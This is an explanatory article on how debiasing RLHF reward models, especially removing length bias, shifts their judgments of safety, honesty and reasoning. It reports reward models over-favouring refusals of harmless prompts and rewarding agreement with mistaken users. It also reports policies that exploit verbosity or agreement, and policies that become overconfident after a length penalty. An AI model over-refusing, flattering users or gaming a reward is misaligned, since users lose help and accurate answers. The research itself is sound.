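# Side effects of debiasing a reward model on its judgments of safety, honesty and reasoning

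## What reward models learn, and what it means to debias one

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judgment because people cannot rate every answer a language model writes during training. Reward models often give extra credit for properties that do not make an answer better, such as length. Debiasing a reward model means changing it to remove that extra credit, and researchers have proposed many ways to do this.

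In one example from *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment. The correct answer, which presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct answer.

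A developer who sees that a reward model favours longer answers will want to remove that preference. But the same model also scores refusals of dangerous requests, admissions of doubt and worked solutions to maths problems, which all tend to differ in length from their alternatives. Removing the preference for length may therefore change how the model scores these too. A side effect is a change, for better or worse, in a judgment that the debiasing did not target.

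### Training on pairs of answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators, or another language model, look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the scores of two answers into a probability that a person would choose the first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r is the reward model's score. The longer wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat scores 0.18 higher than the correct one. If we apply the formula to these scores, the wrong answer has a 54.5% chance of being preferred.

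Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. If annotators had chosen the correct answer about the cat, the scores above would produce a loss of 0.79, and a two-point lead for the correct answer would reduce it to 0.13. The calculation doesn't include the annotators' reasons for their choices. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

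### What developers do with the scores

The first main use is reinforcement learning. A language model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy, writes answers. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drive the policy into strange text on which the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from its starting point:

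$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting policy}$$

The strength beta sets how much a difference in score matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that, at the theoretical optimum, the policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/beta). *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) both use PPO with a beta of 0.05. At that setting, a lead of 0.18 would multiply the odds of the wrong answer about the cat, relative to the correct one, by about 37. This shows how a slight preference in the reward model can become a strong one in the policy, but it isn't a forecast, because real training stops short of the optimum and developers often rescale the scores first.

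The second use, best-of-N selection, involves no further training. The language model generates N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning their size matters as well, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. A debiasing method could therefore leave every ranking intact and still change the policy that reinforcement learning produces.

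### Why preference data teach irrelevant features

Length bias was an early and conspicuous example of what reward models can learn. Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that longer answers tended to score higher. They attributed this partly to annotators, who tend to prefer longer text. A reward model can lower its loss by learning that preference, whether or not the extra words make an answer more helpful.

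Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such patterns in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, a widely used set of preference data. Where only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose the formatted one 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A Bradley-Terry model that could detect only formatting would minimise its loss by giving formatted answers a bonus of about 0.64 points, more than three times the margin by which the wrong answer about the cat won. A real reward model detects much more than formatting, and annotators may have been right to prefer some of those lists.

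To isolate each feature's effect, the same researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger while the rest stayed roughly constant. They varied length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, and asked people to compare the versions. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's, so people mildly disliked what the model rewarded. Across the four reward models tested, the model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The rate was only about 15% for list structure, because people also liked lists.

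More data of the same kind will not necessarily help. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many scoring rules can explain the same choices equally well. If longer answers in the data are usually also more complete, we cannot tell from the choices alone which property the annotators cared about.

### The known biases

The most useful recent survey of these preferences is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models. Four were recent and strong, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. All five showed every bias tested, though not always in the same direction.

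To test for length bias, the researchers used grade-school maths problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming less correct. Each problem came with a correct answer of about 171 words on average, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model indifferent to length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The older model favoured the padded version. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. This is overcorrection, meaning debiasing that reverses a bias or removes useful information along with it.

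Reward models also give higher scores to answers that sound confident. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Agreeing with the user can also raise an answer's score, even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without a user opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The answer that agreed with the mistake then scored highest in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

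The remaining two biases, position and model style, are less familiar. Moving the correct answer to another position in multiple-choice questions changed the results by 2% to 28%. Scores also varied with how closely an answer resembled the typical writing of a particular language model. The average correlation was weak, at around 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

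Researchers do not agree on a complete list of reward model biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds a preference for many paragraphs, which it measures by counting paragraph breaks. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work without a list. They train a language model to propose, in words, what a reward model is responding to, and test each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one.

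### Spurious and partly informative features

A developer can safely remove a bias from a reward model only if the bias concerns a purely spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, given the prompt and the answer's other features, it has no further bearing on the answer's true quality. The definition applies to a particular collection of prompts and answers, so a feature can be spurious in one collection and relevant in another.

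Length is the standard example of a partly informative feature, sometimes a shortcut and sometimes a sign of real quality. RM-Bench provides a rough illustration. To build it, Liu and colleagues had a language model condense detailed answers to their key information. Correct answers to general questions shrank from an average of 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 40, while correct maths solutions shrank only from 500 to 319. Most of the length in the general answers was apparently dispensable, but much of the length in the maths solutions was the working itself. A reward model that ignored length entirely would correctly give no credit for padding, but it could miss a sign that a solution had skipped steps.

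Tone and agreement are also partly informative, since confidence is appropriate when the answer is correct, and so is agreeing with a user who is right. Answer position is the closest to being purely spurious, because reordering a list of options does not change which one is correct.

### Where debiasing can act

Developers can intervene at five points, the earliest of which is the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, rewrite the rejected answer in a pair so that it has the unwanted feature, then train the reward model to keep scoring the preferred answer higher.

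A second option is to change the training objective. Shen and colleagues train a large reward model jointly with a much smaller one, scrambling the smaller model's input with noise so that it can learn little besides length. The small model absorbs the length effect during training and is then discarded.

The third point is in the finished model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from text to score. Fein and colleagues find a direction in these activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and remove it. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, to find and suppress the parts tied to formatting. Neither method retrains the reward model.

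Fourth, a developer can leave the model unchanged and correct its scores, for example by estimating how many points each additional word tends to add and subtracting them. Finally, a developer can correct the reward used in reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues describe a simple version that deducts a fixed number of points for every 100 tokens the policy writes. This deduction affects only that training run, so anyone who later uses the same reward model for best-of-N selection still gets the original bias.

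### Measuring judgments of safety, honesty and reasoning

Finding the side effects of debiasing requires measuring judgments that the debiasing did not target. A reward model judges safety well if it scores a refusal above a helpful answer when the request is harmful, and the helpful answer higher when the request is harmless. It judges honesty well if it scores true answers above false ones and scores expressions of doubt by whether the doubt is warranted. It judges reasoning well if it scores correct solutions above incorrect ones, even when they look equally polished.

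Three public benchmarks test much of this. Each is a fixed set of prompts and answers, and the main measure is how often the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first to be widely used.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Safety | Honesty | Reasoning | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | One better answer, one worse | Safety (740 prompts) | No separate category | Reasoning (1,431, maths and code) | Chat, Chat Hard, Prior Sets |
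| RM-Bench | One correct answer, one wrong, each in three styles | Safety (441) | Chat (129, with planted factual errors) | Math (529), Code (228) | None |
| RewardBench 2 | One correct answer, three wrong (except in Ties) | Safety (450) | Factuality (475) | Math (183) | Precise Instruction Following, Focus, Ties |

Chat Hard consists largely of trick questions, and Prior Sets collects test data from older preference datasets. Focus checks whether an answer stays on topic. Ties contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and rewards a model for not preferring one of those answers over the others.

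An average safety score can hide whether a reward model favours refusing or complying. On RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues found reward models that failed in opposite ways. UltraRM-13b picked the right answer for 94.8% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, but for only 18% of requests for dangerous content. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model used as a reward model, was right on 93% of the dangerous requests and 41.6% of the harmless ones. Refusal is the right choice for 490 of the 740 safety prompts, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would be correct on about two thirds of them. The same model would score very well on safety in RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues pair one refusal with three compliant answers for every safety prompt.

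The benchmarks also cover honesty incompletely. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 test for factual errors, but none of the three benchmarks has a category for hedging. Fein and colleagues give a usable standard for questions within a reward model's competence: the model should score a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong answer below both, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

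RM-Bench is the benchmark that most directly tests the effect of style. It includes each correct and incorrect answer in three versions (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares every correct version with every incorrect one. "Easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy covers pairs with matching styles, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In 2024 the top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs and 46.6% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. But a high hard score doesn't prove that a model is neutral about style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard pairs and only 57.5% on easy ones, as one would expect from a model that prefers plain, short answers. Anyone who debiases a reward model and checks only its hard score could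 therefore miss that the bias has reversed.

How much these scores matter also depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the models' performance had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest-scoring models did little to improve a policy built on a different base model from their own.

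## How removing one feature can change the treatment of others

Debiasing a reward model can change its untargeted judgments in three ways. It can change how much another feature, such as hedging, adds to the score. Even if that amount stays the same, some rankings can reverse because the removed feature carried information about quality. Training a policy on the new scores can also change the answers it learns to write.

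One intervention may change the credit for hedging, lose information and change the policy all at once, but each effect shows up in different answers. Pairs of answers that differ only in hedging would reveal a change in the credit for hedging. Lost information shows up in ordinary pairs, where the better answer is often also the longer one. A change in the policy shows up only in the answers that the policy writes.

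### When the weights on other features change

A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. Its final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·h.

Fein and colleagues intervene just before this final layer. To find a direction for length, they average the activation vectors of verbose correct answers and subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. They then scale the difference to a size of one. If we call this direction p, the product p·h measures how far an activation vector extends along it, and erasing p means subtracting that part:

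$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The new score is w·h − (w·p)(p·h). The same score would result from leaving h alone and replacing the weights w with w − (w·p)p. Along p the new weight is zero, as intended. Along any other direction q of size one, which might represent hedging, the weight becomes

$$w \cdot q - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot q)$$

The term p·q is the overlap between the two directions, which is zero if they are perpendicular and one if they are identical. If w·p is 0.5 and p·q is 0.3, erasing length changes the weight on hedging by −0.15. A weight of 0.10 would become −0.05, so the reward model would start to penalise hedging, though nobody intended that change. With an overlap of −0.3, the weight would rise by 0.15 instead. It would stay the same only if the directions were perpendicular or the model had originally given length no weight.

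Some of the overlap can come from the examples used to find the direction p. If the verbose answers were also more often correct, p would pick up correctness as well as length, so Fein and colleagues compare correct answers only with other correct answers. But the network may also represent two features in overlapping directions, and better examples will not fix that. They found that erasing a single direction worked well for length, hedging and answer position, but poorly for agreement with the user and model style. They suggest that the last two biases are entangled with signs of quality and with each other, so erasing one direction tends to redirect the bias.

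A developer can erase a feature without losing everything that overlaps with it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an example with an activation vector of two numbers. The first is X, which is either +1 or −1. The second is X + Z, where Z is the unwanted feature, also +1 or −1 and independent of X. The formula above would set the second number to zero, while an oblique projection would replace it with X. Both methods remove Z completely, but the average squared change to the vector is 2 with the first and 1 with the second.

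The difference could matter a great deal for a reward model. Let X be correctness and Z be length, and suppose the final layer uses only the second number, so the score is X + Z. Setting that number to zero gives every answer the same score, whether or not it is correct. The oblique projection leaves a score of X, or correctness alone.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) turn this idea into a general method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their motivating example is a classifier that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender from the activations can also make the classifier worse at recognising professions. Their projection removes the unwanted concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and a label the developer wants to protect.

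They also prove that the choice of projection makes no difference if the developer then refits the final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the new weights can compensate. The choice generally does matter if the final layer is left unchanged, as it is in Fein and colleagues' work. However, protecting the treatment of hedging requires examples labelled for hedging, and the method does not guarantee the same protection for unlabelled features.

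### When the removed feature carried information

Removing one feature can have side effects, such as changed rankings, even if the weights of all the other features stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues analyse a method that approximates the reward model's score as a weighted sum of named features, then subtracts the term for the unwanted feature. They prove that, on the data used for the estimate, this sets that feature's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

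Take two solutions to a maths problem. One is correct and shows all its working. The other skips a step and gets the wrong answer, but reads a little more smoothly. Suppose that the reward model gives 0.4 points for every 100 tokens and scores the two solutions as follows:

| Solution | Tokens | Points from other features | Points from length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 400 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
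| Skips a step, wrong | 200 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The reward model scores the correct solution 0.4 points above the one with a missing step. Without the points for length, the correct solution scores 0.4 points lower than the other, and its chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula drops from about 60% to 40%. The model treats smooth prose as it did before, but it was not very good at detecting the missing step, and the points for length had compensated for that.

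The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If a typical refusal has 50 tokens and a typical helpful answer has 350, this reward model gives the helpful answer 1.2 more points for length. Removing that advantage raises the scores of refusals relative to helpful answers on every prompt, harmful or not. The model should then judge responses to dangerous requests more accurately, but responses to harmless ones less accurately.

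*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) seems to show a similar effect. The researchers changed the weights of training pairs according to each pair's estimated effect on RM-Bench, then retrained a reward model. On harmless requests where the correct, helpful answer also had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points. The researchers traced the fall to their method giving less weight to training pairs in which a long helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Retraining can also change how the model weighs other features, so lost information may not fully explain the fall. Lamparth and colleagues say that the model may instead have acquired a new preference for refusing.

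Lamparth and colleagues collect several findings on how much information length carries. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that reward model scores rise with length when the extra words add real content, and concluded that part of the correlation between length and score reflects quality. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, as one would expect if later words tend to add less. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of removing length bias, and both more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Length therefore seems to be informative mainly on certain prompts, and an average over all prompts can hide the loss of that information.

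### When the policy changes

A policy responds to new scores by writing different answers, and features that tend to occur together also tend to move together. Lamparth and colleagues work this out in a simplified model with three features: length, confidence and quality. Among the starting policy's answers, each feature follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The two rewards are

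$$\text{score} = a \cdot \text{length} + b \cdot \text{confidence} + w \cdot \text{quality}$$

$$\text{true reward} = w \cdot \text{quality}$$

In this model length and confidence are both spurious, because neither adds anything to the true reward.

For a single feature x with weight c, applying the optimal policy's factor of e^(score/β) means multiplying the bell curve e^(−x²/2) by e^(cx/β). The result is the same curve with its centre moved from zero to c/β. When features are correlated, a push on one also moves the others, in proportion to the correlation. After training, average confidence is therefore (b + ρa)/β and average quality is (w + σa)/β. Removing length from the score sets a to zero, which gives the following changes:

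$$\Delta\,\text{confidence} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \Delta\,\text{true reward} = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta}$$

Let a = w = 1 and β = 2. Suppose that longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.4) and somewhat better (σ = 0.3). Removing the reward for length then raises average confidence by 0.2 and lowers true reward by 0.15. If longer answers instead tend to be worse (σ = −0.3), because the extra length is mostly padding, confidence still rises by 0.2 but true reward rises by 0.15. Whether the same debiasing raises or lowers true reward therefore depends on how length and quality are related in the policy's own answers.

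Lamparth and colleagues describe the mechanism as optimisation pressure that moves onto correlated features. That description could mislead, because the reward for confidence, b, appears in neither formula. Confidence would rise by 0.2 even if the reward model gave no credit for it, because rewarding length had been holding confidence down and the debiasing stopped that.

Pressure shifts to the remaining features more literally if the developer keeps training until the policy reaches a fixed KL divergence from its starting point. With b = 1, the divergence in the first example is 0.35 before debiasing and 0.25 after it. To get back to 0.35, the developer would have to lower β to about 1.69. Training would then push harder on both remaining features, so confidence would rise by 0.29 instead of 0.2, and true reward would fall by only 0.06.

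Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that language models can write longer answers when they are unsure because they hedge and elaborate more, which would make ρ negative. Reward models also tend to favour confident answers, so penalising length gives a policy an incentive to cut hedges first. Lamparth and colleagues observed rising confidence and falling accuracy when they penalised length in a real training run.

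Removing a reward for length could also make a policy more likely to agree with users, if a correlation found by the same researchers holds elsewhere. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. However, the researchers found no reliable link with length when they measured agreement by the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in a reward model, where training a policy to exploit either verbosity or agreement increased the other.

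Real training runs also show how closely a policy can follow whatever preference remains in the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes four runs on maths problems in which the reward came from a critic, a network that estimates how good an answer is. The critic favoured short answers, and each run corrected for length to a different degree. With no correction, answers became 35.2% shorter during training. With the full correction they became 33.6% longer, and the two intermediate settings gave −4.2% and +12.8%. The full correction was meant to remove the length preference but had evidently reversed it in its effect on the policy. None of the four runs made a large, lasting gain in accuracy, although the experiment doesn't show that the change in length was the reason.

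The correlations ρ and σ are properties of the starting policy's answers, not of the reward model. The same debiased reward model can improve one policy and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no fixed test set can distinguish the possible outcomes.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of debiasing by whether true reward went up or down and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed. The last column of this table gives the conditions for each outcome in the simplified model, assuming a and w are positive.

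| Outcome | True reward | Other spurious features | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | None moves | ρ = 0, σ < 0 |
| Success with redirection | Rises | At least one moves | ρ ≠ 0, σ < 0 |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one moves | ρ ≠ 0, σ ≥ 0 |
| Overcorrection | Falls | None moves | ρ = 0, σ > 0 |
| No effect | Stays the same | None moves | ρ = 0, σ = 0 |

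The example with σ = 0.3 is a harmful substitution, and the one with σ = −0.3 is a success with redirection. A developer could easily mistake the second for a plain success because the policy has improved. But the extra confidence remains and could become the next bias to remove.

Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have removed too much of a spurious feature, in which case a weaker correction would help. Or the feature may have been partly informative, and then even a weak correction may do harm. Lamparth and colleagues propose trying a range of correction strengths to find out which cause applies. In the simplified model, removing a fraction c of the length term changes true reward by −cσaw/β, so if σ is positive, removing any fraction lowers true reward.

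The definition of substitution includes movement in either direction, so it is broader than the word suggests. If ρ were +0.4 in the first example, confidence would fall by 0.2. True reward would still drop by 0.15, so the result would count as substitution in the table, even though the policy's responses had become shorter and less overconfident. Anyone using the table should therefore report which way each feature moved as well as the outcome.

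### Why the size of the scores matters

Debiasing usually changes the spread of the scores, which can affect the policy even if every ranking stays the same. Suppose one answer leads another by 1 point and the KL coefficient β is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by e², or about 7.4. If we halve all the scores, the lead is 0.5 points and the factor falls to e, about 2.7. Doubling β to 1 and keeping the original scores would give the same factor. Shrinking the scores therefore acts like a stronger KL penalty, and the policy stays closer to its starting point in every respect.

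Removing a feature tends to reduce the spread of the scores because it takes away one source of variation. In the first example above, with b = 1, the standard deviation falls from 1.67 to 1.41. Training on these scores without rescaling them to the original spread has the same effect as rescaling them and raising β by about 18%. Some of the change in the policy then comes from weaker training in general. If a policy becomes less overconfident after debiasing, weaker training may be the whole explanation.

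Removing a feature can also widen the spread of scores. Lamparth and colleagues give a case in which a = 0.5, b = w = 1, ρ = −0.6 and σ = −0.4. Length is negatively correlated with both of the other features, so it partly cancels them out. Removing it raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41, which has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

To separate the two effects, Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the debiased scores to their original spread before comparing policies. This may not be enough, because many training programs already divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, which changes the effective strength of the penalty as training goes on. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores during training.

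### What the account assumes

Lamparth and colleagues say their simplified model is not meant to describe real training, and its numbers can't be taken literally. With a β of 0.05, a common setting in practice, the first example would raise average confidence by eight standard deviations. The model is more useful for showing the direction of a side effect and what determines it.

The results might depend on the score being a simple weighted sum, so the researchers added a term for the square of length and simulated 100,000 preference pairs in each of 50 runs per setting. The squared term made the side effects larger but did not change their direction, as long as the developer had estimated the effect of length from a sample with the same average length as the starting policy's answers. The simulations produced the predicted outcome in all eight settings tested. This confirms the algebra but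 is little evidence about real reward models, because the simulated data came from the same kind of formula as the predictions.

In one setting of the simulation, removing the estimated effect of length lowered true reward by 0.10. Repeating the estimate on a sample of unusually short answers, where the score happened to fall as length increased, produced a correction that rewarded length and raised true reward by 0.14. The reward model and the starting policy were the same in both cases. A developer who measures length bias on one kind of answer and applies the correction to another may therefore get the opposite of the intended effect.

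A second assumption is that someone has listed the relevant features in advance. A policy can always exploit a feature that isn't on the list, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result rules out substitution only among the features measured. They also assume that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is sometimes doubtful. For example, the number of exclamation marks can't vary freely in a very short answer.

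The most difficult question is who decides that a feature is spurious. Preference data cannot settle it, and different groups of people give different answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Findeis and colleagues (2025) in which a rule of preferring neutral answers to informative ones matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in one dataset and 40.8% in another. Experts also disagree. In another study Lamparth and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated the same answers with the same scoring guide but agreed only weakly, because they worked from incompatible clinical frameworks.

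They reply that a developer who targets a feature has declared it spurious, and they take that declaration as given in their classification. This makes the table usable, but the declaration could still be wrong. Whether a change counts as a success or an overcorrection also depends on a measure of true reward, which someone has to choose as well.

They also answer the objection that features such as length are partly informative. Their definition treats any feature with some bearing on quality as relevant, so a policy that shifts onto such a feature doesn't count as having found a new bias. The method will then miss some cases of substitution, but it should not raise false alarms. This answer is reasonable for features that the developer did not target, but it works less well for the target itself. Length would often count as relevant under the same definition, and only the developer's declaration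 makes it spurious. The developer can't use a single label to say that length deserves some of its credit but not all of it.

Fein and colleagues want a reward model to ignore length only when correctness is held fixed. But their method erases the length direction from every answer, including those in which length is the clearest sign that a solution has skipped a step.

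## Balancing length in the training data

One way to remove a reward model's preference for length is to balance its training data. A developer selects or reweights the preference pairs until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones, then trains the reward model in the usual way.

### How balancing works

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted preference pairs into bins by the difference in length between the two answers. Suppose that the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200. They would drop 100 of the 300 at random to equalize the counts. A developer who wanted to keep all the data could instead give each of the 300 a weight of two thirds.

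To see why this should work, imagine a reward model that detects only length and gives c points per token. If the preferred answer is d tokens longer than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is log(1 + e^(−cd)). After balancing, every pair with a difference of d has a counterpart with a difference of −d, and together they contribute

$$\log(1 + e^{-cd}) + \log(1 + e^{cd})$$

This sum is smallest when c is zero, so training does not push the model to reward length alone. But a real model can combine length with other features, so it could still learn to reward length on some prompts and penalise it on others.

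Singhal and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, and Stack uses upvotes to rank answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair and was told to make the rejected one unhelpful. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out pairs. They also measured the correlation between score and length among eight generated answers to the same prompt.

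| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy, ordinary reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation, ordinary reward model | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing replaced the preference for longer answers with a slight preference for shorter ones. On RLCD, it barely changed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell by about 7 points. The balanced WebGPT model was less accurate than always picking the longer answer. Its accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 test pairs is only about two standard errors better than guessing.

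The ordinary WebGPT model had apparently learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs during training and found that the models were unsure about most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, largely followed length. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from having less data, since balancing RLCD discards at least a quarter of the pairs. The researchers did not report a model trained on an equally small random sample, which would have shown how much of the loss came from having less data.

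Another change to the data worked better, although it did not target length. The researchers added pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. This reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets. Accuracy rose slightly on two of them and stayed the same on RLCD. The extra pairs presumably taught the models to check whether an answer was relevant, which gave them something other than length to rely on.

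### Does lower accuracy mean worse judgment?

If longer answers win most of the test pairs, a reward model can gain accuracy by scoring longer answers higher. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore report accuracy separately for pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter one did. A model that ranked answers purely by length would score 100% on the first group. They argue that a fall in accuracy on this group can mean that the model relies less on length, while its judgment is as good as before.

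In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) report results on WebGPT that can be used to test this argument. They repeated the balancing method with a different base model, Vicuna-7B, and accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, a loss of 3.2 points before rounding. They also divided the test pairs by length. The last column below is the simple average of the two middle columns, so a model gains no advantage by favouring long or short answers. The last row shows their method, ALBM.

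| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer shorter | Preferred answer not shorter | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 35.8% | 80.6% | 58.2% |
| Balanced | 59.1% | 62.8% | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 53.5% | 69.5% | 61.5% |

When the preferred answer was at least as long as the other, balancing raised the error rate from 19.5% to 44.3%. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and take the increase as a sign that the method fails to account for people's legitimate wishes for longer answers. But they assigned the label based on which answer won, without checking whether the prompt called for detail. Removing any strong preference for length would increase errors on these pairs, whether or not that preference was justified.

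The balanced model is slightly better than the ordinary one by the simple average, so the 3.2-point loss is weak evidence that balancing damaged the model's judgment of anything other than length. The loss matters if the longer answers really were more complete, but we can't tell from the annotators' choices alone whether they were.

### What the trained policies did

Policies trained on the balanced reward models give mixed results. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. Simulated annotators built from language models preferred the balanced policy 57% of the time. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers, so this win for much shorter ones is fairly convincing. On RLCD, however, the balanced policy won only 44% of comparisons. The researchers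 report no balanced policy for WebGPT.

Bu and colleagues did train such a policy on WebGPT. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers 25% of the time and the ordinary policy's 45% of the time; the rest were ties. The debiased policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy and 198 before reinforcement learning. This looks like overcorrection, but a judge biased toward long answers would also have rated such short ones lower.

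In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, Stack had the second-largest fall in accuracy but still produced a better policy, so accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning. Neither team measured how confident the policies sounded or how often they agreed with users, so bias substitution could have gone unnoticed in any of these runs.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

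Bu and colleagues argue that balancing fails because it treats every prompt alike. A request for a simple explanation of a difficult idea may call for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy may need only a sentence or two. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), calculates the score as

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + w(\text{prompt}) \times \text{length score}$$

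Three small output layers on the same language model produce the quality score, the length score and the weight w. Training pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. It also pushes the weights of the layers that produce these two scores to be perpendicular, and it fits the combined score to the annotators' choices. If one answer has a length score 1 point higher than another, its combined score gains 0.8 points from length on a prompt where w is 0.8, and 0.1 points where w is 0.1.

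On WebGPT, ALBM was 63.2% accurate, one percentage point above the ordinary model, and its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. It also had the best simple average in the table above, so a renewed preference for long answers can't explain the gain. The resulting policy wrote 228 tokens on average. It beat the ordinary policy in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%.

ALBM did less well elsewhere. Its accuracy was higher than the ordinary model's on a set of dialogues (65.1% against 63.4%) but lower on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%). It also trailed the ordinary model slightly when the researchers replaced Vicuna-7B with either of two other base models. It beat balancing in all four tests, however. A more basic limitation is that the prompt weight comes from the same annotators as everything else. If they overrated long answers to legal questions, for example, ALBM would learn to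 reward length on those questions.

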